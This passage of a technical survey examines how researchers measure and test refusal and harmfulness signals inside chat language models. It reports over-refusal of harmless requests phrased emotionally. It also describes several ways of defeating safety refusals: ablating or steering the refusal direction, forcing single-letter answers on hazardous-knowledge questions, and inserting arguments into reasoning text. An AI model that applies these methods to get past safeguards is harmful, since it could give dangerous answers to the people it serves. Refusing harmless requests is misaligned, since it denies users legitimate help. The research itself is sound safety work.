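The last term is never negative, so the norm can shrink only if the update points sufficiently against the existing vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that this is unlikely to happen consistently in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that even perpendicular updates lengthen the vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives a norm of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ independent updates of length 1. The norm grows faster when later updates are larger or point the same way as the stream, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential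 growth with depth in the models it examined.

In most current models, each attention and MLP component first rescales its input to a standard size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next layer's computation therefore depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length. This is the main reason to divide the projection by the norm, because if both grow in proportion, the next component receives the signal at the same strength. However, the resulting cosine with the harmfulness direction falls when an unrelated part of the activation grows, even if harmful and harmless prompts remain just as easy to separate.

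### Does the harmfulness signal grow through the layers?

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tracked the last token's alignment with a harmfulness direction through every layer of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used linear discriminant analysis to fit a separate direction at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, alignment for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose to 0.4 or more in the late layers. In a sample of 500 prompts, the average alignment for harmful prompts rose at every step from layer 8 to layer 32 in all four models, while the average for harmless prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero.

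This rise survives division by the norm, because the measure is already a cosine:

$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert} \cdot \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}.$$

Longer activations alone could not produce it. The raw projection must have grown faster than the norm, unlike in the two-layer example.

The rise is harder to interpret because the direction $v_\ell$ changes from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt report cosine similarities above 0.97 between directions fitted on different samples of prompts, but these compare directions within a layer, so they don't show that the direction at layer 8 resembles the one at layer 32. Linear discriminant analysis also depends on the spread within each group, so a change in that spread can change the cosine even if the gap between harmful and harmless prompts stays the same.

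A rising cosine also doesn't establish that separability is rising. Mohammad and Bayazıt try to connect the two through the Fisher ratio, which is the squared gap between the group means divided by the variance within groups. They argue that if this ratio never falls with depth, the average harmful projection can't fall either. But the ratio can rise because the spread shrinks, even while the gap narrows. If the gap falls from 4 to 3 while the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the ratio rises from 4 to 9.

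The pattern is less regular in individual prompts than in the averages. For jailbreak prompts in Llama, the cosine rose in 83% of layer-to-layer steps, compared with 49% for harmless prompts. The paper suggests that jailbreaks produce the pattern because they reveal their intent gradually over the course of the prompt. However, successive layers do not process successive words, because attention gives the last token access to the entire prompt from the first layer onwards.

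The shape of the curve improves detection only a little. A classifier that used seven summary features of the curve, including its total rise and the layer where it first crossed a threshold, had an average F1 of 86.3 on eight benchmarks with Llama, compared with 84.7 for the cosine at the final layer alone. Removing the division by the activation's length lowered the seven-feature classifier's score to 85.1, so this correction helped about as much as the shape did.

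The layer with the strongest signal did not have the most influence on refusal. Removing the direction at the point where the cosine rose most steeply, typically layers 14–18, cut Llama's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 30, where the cosine was higher, only cut them to 88.0%. By layer 30, earlier layers may already have passed on the information that later layers needed. The paper gives no result for removing a random direction, so some of the larger drop could come from disrupting the middle of the network.

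### A gap between averages, corrected for the norm

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also correct for the norm, but they measure a gap between groups. They trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating example replies, by imitating replies preceded by written reasoning, and by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and divided the difference $r$ by the average activation norm:

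$$\hat{r}^{(\ell)} = \frac{r^{(\ell)}}{\mu^{(\ell)}}.$$

A length of 0.2 means the gap between the two averages is a fifth of the length of a typical activation. This measure doesn't account for how widely the prompts vary, so the layer with the largest value may not separate the groups best.

With either plain imitation or preference optimisation, the corrected gap peaked at layers 22–27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 22–30 in Qwen3-8B, then declined. With written reasoning, the gap rose gradually in both models, without a sharp peak. In Gemma-2-9B under preference optimisation, the gap was instead largest in the late layers.

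Mohammad and Bayazıt's cosine kept rising to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while this measure fell after layer 27 under two of the three training methods. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used differently trained versions of the model, used different prompts and fitted the direction differently. But a statement such as "the signal peaks at layer 25" is incomplete without the measure and the training method.

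Nguyen and colleagues then compared steering the five layers with the largest corrected gap against steering the five where activation patching had the largest effect. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering the large-gap layers at a nominal strength of 20 reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, while steering the layers chosen by patching at the same strength reduced them by 5.8 points. They conclude that steering works better in layers that recognise harm than in layers that carry out the refusal.

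The choice of unit may explain some of this difference. According to the paper's notation, the steering vector is a multiple of $\hat{r}^{(\ell)}$, and the researchers chose the large-gap layers because $\hat{r}^{(\ell)}$ is longest there. The same nominal strength would then give those layers a larger push. The other five layers are also later in the network, where activations tend to be longer and there are fewer subsequent layers for the push to affect. A fairer comparison would push both sets of layers by the same fraction of their activation norm.

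### A refusal score in standard deviations

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, measured how emotional wording affects refusal. They took 512 harmful and harmless requests and put a sentence or two about the user's feelings before each one. The calm version of a preface might be "My thoughts are calm", and the emotional version "My thoughts are racing". The request itself stayed the same. They trained a probe at the last prompt token to separate refused from answered requests, converted it to a direction $w$ of length 1, and defined the refusal coordinate as

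$$q = \frac{w \cdot h}{\sigma_q},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the projections over the calm requests used to build the measure. They did not subtract a mean, so a value of $q$ has no meaning by itself, but a change of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation.

The calm requests include both harmful and harmless ones, so $\sigma_q$ contains the gap between the groups as well as the variation within them. With equal numbers in each group, a gap $\Delta$ between the means and a standard deviation $s$ within each group, the gap in units of $\sigma_q$ is

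$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2 + \Delta^2/4}}.$$

This value can never exceed 2. A model with a gap of 4 and a spread of 1 gets 1.79, and one with a gap of 10 and the same spread gets only 1.96. The coordinate works for tracking shifts within a single model, which is how Miao and colleagues use it, but it would hide most of the difference between these two models.

Emotional wording raised the coordinate for harmless requests in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It also raised the score comparing refusal words with compliant ones at the first token. The refusal rate rose from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3-8B. Harmful requests showed no such consistent shift.

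### Baselines from random directions

An activation has a projection onto any direction, and a large enough push along any direction changes a model's output, so a measured strength needs a baseline. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed activation and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the average for a random direction.

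That comparison is too easy to pass, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the standard deviation among ordinary prompts is 5 along the harmfulness direction and 0.5 along a typical random one. A projection of 5 onto the harmfulness direction is then routine, but it looks exceptional compared with projections onto the random direction. A variance-matched baseline avoids this by using only random directions along which ordinary prompts vary about as much as they do along the harmfulness direction.

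*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with three kinds of baseline. One consists of random directions from the whole space. Another, which comes close to variance matching, draws random directions from the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The third keeps the researcher's own prompts but scrambles the labels. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, the scrambled direction is

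$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $n$ is now the number of pairs. This estimates how large a direction would emerge from the same prompts if the labels meant nothing. The scrambled directions can still overlap with the original one, so they are not necessarily free of the signal under test.

Results can look quite different when compared with a baseline. Miao and colleagues pushed activations towards refusal by one standard deviation and measured how often the models refused harmless requests. They used either the refusal direction or the part of it that lies within a "refusal subspace", which is spanned by 32 sparse autoencoder features with directions similar to the refusal direction.

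| Direction added | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.19% | 6.25% |
| Random direction | 15.63% | 8.85% |
| Refusal direction | 23.96% | 8.85% |
| Random subspace | 17.71% | 9.38% |
| Refusal subspace | 32.81% | 11.72% |

In Llama, the refusal direction clearly outperformed the random one. In Qwen, the two directions produced the same refusal rate, and pushing the opposite way along either one also raised refusals, to 8.33%. However, the refusal direction had a larger effect than the random one on Qwen's first-token score (0.41 compared with 0.26).

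A baseline should also include several random directions, since a single one may affect refusal by chance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, each with the same length as the steering vector. Its main standardised effect, averaged over models, ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the random direction. The paper warns that this effect is not a Cohen's $d$, since it compares one perturbation with other perturbations rather than comparing two populations.

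Detection needs the same kind of baseline. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced their harmfulness directions in Llama with random ones, the F1 score fell from 86.3 to 77.2, still far above the roughly 50 expected from guessing with balanced classes. Much of the classifier's performance therefore doesn't depend on finding a harmfulness direction. The curves along random directions may reflect the length or style of the prompts.

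### Comparing scores between models

Raw projections are not automatically comparable across models. Suppose a prompt has a projection of 8 in each of two models. If harmless prompts have a mean projection of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first model, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 in the second, the prompt is 8 standard deviations above the harmless mean in the first model and 0.3 in the second. Cosines are not automatically comparable either, because models differ in how many dimensions their activations have and how much those activations have in common across all prompts.

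A common calibration gives every model the same harmless reference prompts, in each model's own chat format, and converts each score into a percentile among them. In every model, a score at the 99th percentile then means that only 1% of the reference prompts score higher. The resolution depends on the number of reference prompts, and 100 are too few to distinguish a one-in-1,000 score from a one-in-100 score. The percentiles also apply only to prompts like those in the reference set.

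Calibration makes scores comparable across models as measures of how unusual a prompt is, but equal scores may not have equal effects on refusal. When Son and colleagues steered along refusal directions at the same nominal strengths, refusals rose sharply in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. To compare effects, researchers would need to measure how refusal changes with the score in each model.

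### Does a higher score mean more refusals?

The simplest model of this relationship is an S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(a + b s),$$

where $s$ is the score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With $a = -4$ and $b = 2$, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give refusal rates of 12%, 50% and 88%. Raising the score from 4 to 5 adds less than two percentage points. Near the middle, the curve behaves almost like a threshold. At the top it is saturated, so a higher score predicts almost no further increase.

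Among natural prompts, higher scores tend to go with refusal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.835 between the projection and a measure of refusal confidence at layer 42 of Qwen3-Next-80B, the best layer. The projection therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in refusal confidence. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers appear to have fitted the direction on the same dataset and then picked the layer with the highest value.

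Steering a model at increasing strengths directly produces a dose-response curve. Joad and colleagues did this on a test set where the model initially refused half of the prompts. Directions based on safety and content-policy refusals raised the refusal rate steeply, and their effect levelled off early. Directions based on incomplete questions or the model's limited capabilities raised it more gradually and needed more strength to level off, so the directions differ in their effects at moderate strengths.

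Refusals are also hardest to count at high steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a search for refusal phrases against an independent judge on 160 replies, spread evenly over eight steering strengths. Agreement fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at a strength of 20, where many replies had collapsed into repetition. Since the sample had equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals at each strength, 50% is no better than guessing. If a refusal curve levels off or falls at high strength, the cause may be broken text rather than a limit on refusal.

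A steering strength that has little effect on one model can also badly damage another. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the version of Llama trained by plain imitation, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable up to the highest strengths they used.

Even when a stronger safety signal accompanies more refusals, it may not cause them. Miao and colleagues tested this by partly reversing the shift that emotional wording causes along the refusal direction. They moved activations back at the last prompt token by a distance that should undo about 30% of the shift in Llama and 59% in Qwen. If the shift explained the rise in the first-token refusal score, that rise should have shrunk by similar proportions. It shrank only from 0.73 to 0.71 in Llama and from 3.23 to 3.18 in Qwen. Llama's refusal rate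 stayed at 21.35%. Emotional wording probably affects refusal mainly through other differences in the activations, including those at earlier tokens, and the shift along the refusal direction accompanies them.

Their own method, which reverses the shift in the 32 selected features, worked better but removed only part of the effect without amplification. The first-token increase fell to 0.61 in Llama and 2.09 in Qwen. To bring refusals of harmless emotional requests down to 7.29% in both models, they had to multiply the correction by 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. Multiplying it by more than 10 in Qwen reduced refusals little further and substantially lowered the model's general ability. Miao and colleagues caution that these amplified interventions don't show how much of the original refusal depended on the features.

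### The same question in a different format

A change of format can lower the refusal signal without making the content less dangerous. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both as multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and in an open-ended form without the options. They sampled ten open-ended replies per question from Llama. When more than half of these were refusals, Llama still almost always chose a letter in the multiple-choice version, and it chose correctly about as often as for questions it never refused.

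The researchers computed a refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts. They then measured its cosine similarity with Llama's layer 11 activations at the template token that closes the user's turn.

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Mostly refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
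| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

They describe this as a threefold suppression, which treats zero as the baseline. The open-ended questions are about 27% of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one, and the multiple-choice versions only about 2%, so the multiple-choice format removes nearly all of the excess over harmless prompts.

Llama usually refused the open-ended questions, even though their typical cosine was about 0.11. A threshold of 0.185, halfway between the harmless and harmful references, would therefore miss a typical open-ended question. Among these questions, however, the ones Llama refused more often had higher cosines, as expected.

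In Qwen, the differences were in the same order but close to zero, and the two groups compared had only 40 and 27 refused questions. The researchers treat this result as suggestive.

The two conditions differed in more than format. The multiple-choice prompts included four options and a system prompt describing an exam assistant, while the open-ended prompts had a system prompt asking for accurate answers. A follow-up test on questions that Llama mostly refused kept the options and varied the instructions. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Only describing the question as multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The single-letter instruction is therefore the main cause of the change in behaviour, but the paper doesn't report cosines for these variants, so it is less clear which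 part of the prompt lowered the alignment at layer 11.

The researchers propose that the model selects an answer quickly, and that this suppresses a refusal, which develops more slowly. One result supports this: removing ten attention heads that promote answer letters raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while removing random heads had almost no effect. But these heads are in layers 24–31, so they can't have caused the lower cosine at layer 11. The correct letter also becomes readable only after layer 11, at layers 15–18. Something earlier in the model must already distinguish the two formats, perhaps a representation of the kind of reply the user asked for.

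A low refusal reading in the multiple-choice format therefore doesn't show that Llama failed to recognise the hazardous content. The study measured only a refusal direction. A harmfulness direction might give the same reading in both formats if it were measured at the end of the question, before the options and the instruction to answer with a letter.

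## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A strong signal can have no effect on the model's refusals, because later layers may not use it, may rely on another copy of it, or may use it for something else. Interventions can test whether the model uses the signal, but each kind supports a different conclusion and can mislead in a different way.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Every harmful request gives (1, 1, 1), every harmless one gives (0, 0, 0), and the later layers compute the evidence for refusal as

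$$E = \max(b, c) + \max(0,\, a - 3).$$

The model refuses if $E$ is above 0.5. A probe on any one coordinate has an AUROC of 1. But $a$ never exceeds 1 on a real request, so the second term is always zero, and the model would refuse the same requests without $a$. The probe can't detect this because the three coordinates always agree.

Trained networks can also encode information that they barely use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, which open bracket had to be closed next, and a measure of distance. Removing the depth and distance information barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket due to be closed destroyed it.

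*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result for vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them did change the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count.

Inspecting a probe's weights is not enough to show which features the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe into sparse autoencoder features and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features chosen with the help of activation statistics changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as ablating those whose directions best matched the probe.

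### Steering can create activations the model never produces

If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, later layers must respond to that direction, and the added signal is enough to raise refusals at the strength tested. But the signal may not cause refusals in normal use. In the three-coordinate example, adding 4 to $a$ for a harmless request gives (4, 0, 0), so $E$ is 1 and the model refuses, even though $a$ has no effect on refusals in normal use.

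*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common intervention methods, including one that shifts activations along a difference of means. In every case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other.

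Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and $v$ has no effect. A shift is more serious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, because the output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. The damage depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, so Grant and colleagues don't claim that every unnatural activation invalidates a result.

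Part of the problem is that steering moves activations in a straight line. If natural activations lay on a circle, the midpoint between two of them would fall inside the circle, where no natural activation occurs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead steers activations along a curve fitted to natural ones.

A random-direction baseline is a simpler safeguard and can overturn a result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, applied the reply-inversion idea of Zhao and colleagues to newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the judgments by Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with the steering strength matched to a random control, the harmfulness direction reversed no judgments. Reblitz-Richardson therefore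 bases the paper's causal claim about steering on Qwen alone.

### Ablation and redundant components

Ablation tests whether the model needs a signal. If removing a direction reduces refusals, and random removals of the same size do not, the model was relying on something along that direction.

A null result is harder to interpret. In the three-coordinate example, removing $b$ or $c$ alone changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, and the refusals stop only when both are removed. A researcher who tested one coordinate at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In real models, the backup may even be inactive until the ablation, like the dormant features that Prakash and colleagues found.

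In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) dealt with redundancy by ablating components in groups. They studied four open models of about 2 to 24 billion parameters. In each model, they took a refusal direction from one layer and removed it from the outputs of different groups of earlier attention and MLP components. They then used Llama Guard 3 to measure how often the model gave harmful answers.

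Intervening on 28–48% of the earlier components reproduced 88–101% of the effect of removing the direction directly from the residual stream. Intervening on the remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B (1.6%) and Phi-4-mini (3.3%). The effect was larger in Mistral Small 3.2 (17.8%) and Qwen3-4B (34.6%), which suggests that these two models also carry a weaker refusal signal in those components.

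The selected group of components is sufficient to reproduce the effect, but it may not be the smallest or the only such group. Removing one component can change what the others do, so the search's result depends partly on the order of removal. Breaking ties at random gave somewhat different groups that shared a core of 8 to 12 components.

Siu and colleagues traced a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts. In all four models, attention made the largest single contributions to it, while the MLPs made smaller ones and sometimes opposed it. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write most of the refusal evidence, but they measured scores for refusal words, whereas the direction may mostly represent harmfulness. Both findings could hold if attention supplies the information that later MLPs turn into refusal words.

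The paper's other main claim, that refusal is concentrated in particular coordinates, is weaker. Siu and colleagues base it on their finding that about half of the coordinates carry the refusal signal. They selected the coordinates that account for 95% of the direction's squared length, which took 51–54% of them. A random direction whose coordinates follow a bell curve would need about 55%. Their control rotated the direction but not the activations. This amounts to testing an unrelated direction, which would not be expected to produce the effect.

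Ablating the same direction in different ways can give opposite results. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. Removing the direction from the activations at a single layer instead raised refusals from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from answered to refused and 17 from refused to answered, while ablating five random directions changed none. The single-layer result shows that the direction affects refusal, but that ablating it does not always reduce refusals.

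### What a patch carries

Activation patching is less artificial than steering because it uses real activations. If patching an activation from a harmful request into the run for a harmless one produces a refusal, something in the difference between the two activations is enough to change the outcome. But the patch transfers every difference, including topic, wording and length as well as harmfulness.

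*SafeDepth* gives an example with two closely matched requests, one for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities and one for a tutorial that teaches attackers to exploit them. The researchers copied the layer-16 activation at the final input token of the harmful request into the run for the benign one. The response began with a statement that the model could not provide tutorials, then outlined how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. Substituting a random vector of the same length did not produce this opening. The copied activation seems to have transferred a tendency to refuse without changing the task, but this result comes from a single pair of prompts.

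Researchers can narrow a patch by transferring only the part of the activation that lies in a subspace (along one or a few chosen directions), but this introduces another risk. Suppose coordinate $u$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate $v$ is 0 for every request, but later layers would produce a refusal if it exceeded 0.3. A researcher takes the component of a harmful activation, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction between the two coordinates and patches it into a harmless activation, (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses because $v$ now exceeds 0.3. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the diagonal direction to decide when to refuse, although neither coordinate causes refusals in normal use.

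*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the dispute over this problem. Makelov and colleagues showed that subspace patching can succeed through such a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. The review also cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is another reason to use closely matched prompts.

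### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson used matched prompts and subspace patches to test which information a model's refusal depends on. The model might refuse because it represents the request as morally wrong in a broad sense, or because of a narrower signal of harm.

The study used pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral content. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer and the other for help managing the employer's funds honestly. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson patched information from one request into the model's run on the other, then measured projections onto two directions at the template token just before the reply. These were a refusal direction and a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

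The patches then had to pass through a moral subspace. Its directions came from comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones, ranked by how strongly they captured the differences. If $h$ and $h'$ are the original and substitute activations, and $P_k$ keeps only the part along the first $k$ directions, the restricted patch is

$$\tilde{h}_k = h + P_k(h' - h).$$

The transfer coefficient $R(k)$ is the change in a projection from the restricted patch, divided by the change from the full patch. For example, if the full patch lowers the refusal projection by 0.083 and the restricted patch lowers it by 0.028, $R(k)$ is 0.34.

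| Moral directions in the patch | Refusal effect reproduced | Moral-judgment effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Random directions had almost no effect on either. Patching along a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, so the moral subspace added nothing beyond what that direction supplied. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and does not use most of the moral information that the model uses for judgments.

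The numbers don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, the other two-thirds comes from other differences between the paired requests. The experiment shows that most of this remainder lies outside the moral subspace, but doesn't identify what it is.

This causal result comes from one model and 42 request pairs, 23 in the original set and 19 in a replication. Refusal levelled off in both sets, but the judgment values come from pairs common to both, so only the refusal curve was replicated. The only confidence interval reported for the difference between the refusal and judgment effects, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. By the paper's estimate, it would take about 140 pairs to determine whether the two effects differ.

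The study also measured refusal as a projection rather than in the model's replies, so a patch that moves the projection may not change what the model writes. In a separate test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo-3 refused at most about 17% of the harmful ones, so there was little refusal behaviour to change.

### A control that scored below chance

Reblitz-Richardson also tried to answer the question without patching, by measuring how much of the refusal direction's length lies within the moral subspace. A low value would suggest that refusal has little to do with moral content, but only if the measurement can detect moral content when it is present.

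As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one of three known moral directions, built the subspace from the other two, and measured how much of the omitted direction fell inside it. The result was 0.40 to 0.47 at the template token before OLMo-3's reply, depending on which direction was omitted. The null used random directions that varied in the same way as the activations, and 95% of these random directions scored below 0.557. The known moral directions therefore scored no higher than random directions could, so a low score for the refusal direction was uninformative.

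Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, traces the failure to the small number of effective dimensions at this token, which it measures with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give only 2. At this token in OLMo-3, the ratio is 14.7, although each activation has 4,096 coordinates. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a typical random direction would have about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace, much the same as the known moral directions.

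The control did pass at the words of the text, where known moral directions scored 0.52 to 0.64 against a null of about 0.26. The refusal direction scored 0.14. But that direction comes from the template token, not the words of the text, so the overlap would probably be low whether or not moral content affects the refusal.

Comparing two directions from the same template token avoids this difficulty. In OLMo-3, the cosine similarity between the refusal and moral-judgment directions was 0.10, below the null distribution's 95th percentile of 0.41. This only means that the test found no link, because most unrelated pairs of directions would also fall below that threshold. It does not establish the "active separation" that Reblitz-Richardson describes.

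### Different results in Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same approach produced different results in other models. Comparable patching tests were run only on Llama and Qwen, and GPT-OSS-20B received only a correlational test.

| Model | Evidence | Reblitz-Richardson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Refusal 0.24, judgment 0.66, harm direction alone 0.33 | Refusal depends on harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal 0.85, judgment 0.79, harm direction alone 0.59 | Refusal depends on broad moral content |
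| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal 0.54, harm direction alone 0.38, gap to judgment 0.12 | More than the harm direction, otherwise undetermined |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cosine with harm direction 0.49, with other moral directions 0.13 | Refusal is associated with harm |

The table compares Llama at layer 12 with OLMo-3 at layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo-3 had transfers of 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10. The two models still differ at that layer, but by much less than in the table.

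Reblitz-Richardson moved to layer 12 because patching Llama at layer 16 gave a puzzling result. Adding harmful content at layer 16 raised the refusal projection by 0.142, but removing it had no consistent effect. Removing it did lower the projection at layers 8, 12 and 14. Llama had probably already passed on the information that leads to a refusal by layer 16. If so, a removal test at that layer alone would have wrongly suggested that the harmful content didn't affect refusal.

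The Qwen study had only 19 pairs, too few to show whether the gap between refusal and judgment was real. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero.

In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson changed the reasoning text instead of patching activations. Inserting an analysis that called a benign request harmful made the model refuse all seven requests tested. Inserting an argument that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply with six of ten, and with five of the same ten in a repeat. This is direct evidence that the reasoning affects the outcome, though from few prompts. The projection onto the refusal direction also fell as the inserted argument became stronger, but projections onto about one in five random directions changed at least as much, so the drop can't show that the argument worked through the refusal direction.

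### One later layer can change the outcome

*SafeDepth* tested whether a clear harmfulness signal is enough to prevent a harmful answer. It used a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which single layers can be switched on or off without altering the prompt. A probe at the final input token separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

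The researchers then changed whether one later layer ran while the model processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer did the reverse in one. In another 170 combinations that began with a refusal, the model still refused. In one case, skipping layer 21 led the model to write a fake news report about a government disaster, which it declined to write when that layer ran. Layer 21 comes after layer 16, so the strong harmfulness reading at layer 16 was identical in both runs.

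A readable harmfulness signal at layer 16 therefore did not guarantee a refusal. The reversals were rare, at six out of 176 for refusals, and may have involved prompts the model was already close to answering. The test also doesn't show that layer 21 uses the harmfulness signal. Skipping the layer removes everything it does, so the same reversals could occur if the layer only affects how a reply begins.

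Restoring all the skipped layers had a larger effect. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.67% to 9.6% when the researchers restored the layers only while the model read the prompt, and to 36.4% when they restored them only while it wrote the answer. Much of the computation that affects refusal in this model evidently happens before it starts its reply. However, restoring the layers only for the prompt also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12.0% to 27.6%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often in general.

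### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of the input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied it to six Qwen and Llama models. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with the one from a paired harmless prompt, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run. If $P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the probabilities for the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P^*_{hf}(M)$ are those after replacing component $M$, the indirect effect is

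$$IE(M) = \lVert P_{hf} - P_{hl} \rVert_1 - \lVert P^*_{hf}(M) - P_{hl} \rVert_1 .$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "I" 0.2 after the harmless prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 after the harmful one. The distance is then 1.4. If the replacement changes the harmful run's probabilities to 0.5 each, the distance falls to 0.6, so the indirect effect is 0.8.

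Late MLPs had positive effects in all six models, reaching about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while most attention components had effects near zero. The final layer had a negative effect: replacing its activations moved the probabilities further from the harmless run. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs produce a signal about harmfulness and that the final layer acts as a gate that determines whether the model complies.

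The experiment doesn't support such a specific account. Its measure covers every possible next token, so any difference between the prompts can affect it, and many of the pairs differ in subject as well as harmfulness. One pair contrasts a bomb with a book, and another contrasts firearms with computers. In the bomb and book example, the most likely next token was "calor" before the intervention and "shelter" after some of the replacements. Neither word begins a refusal or an answer, so the change can't show a shift from refusing to complying.

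For the test of whole layers, the paper describes replacing every token's hidden state at a layer. If the prompts line up token by token, all later computation would be the same as in the harmless run, and every layer would show the largest possible effect. But the middle layers had effects near zero, so either the researchers replaced less than the paper describes or the tokens did not line up. The negative effect in the final layer may only reflect a mismatch between activations from two different prompts.

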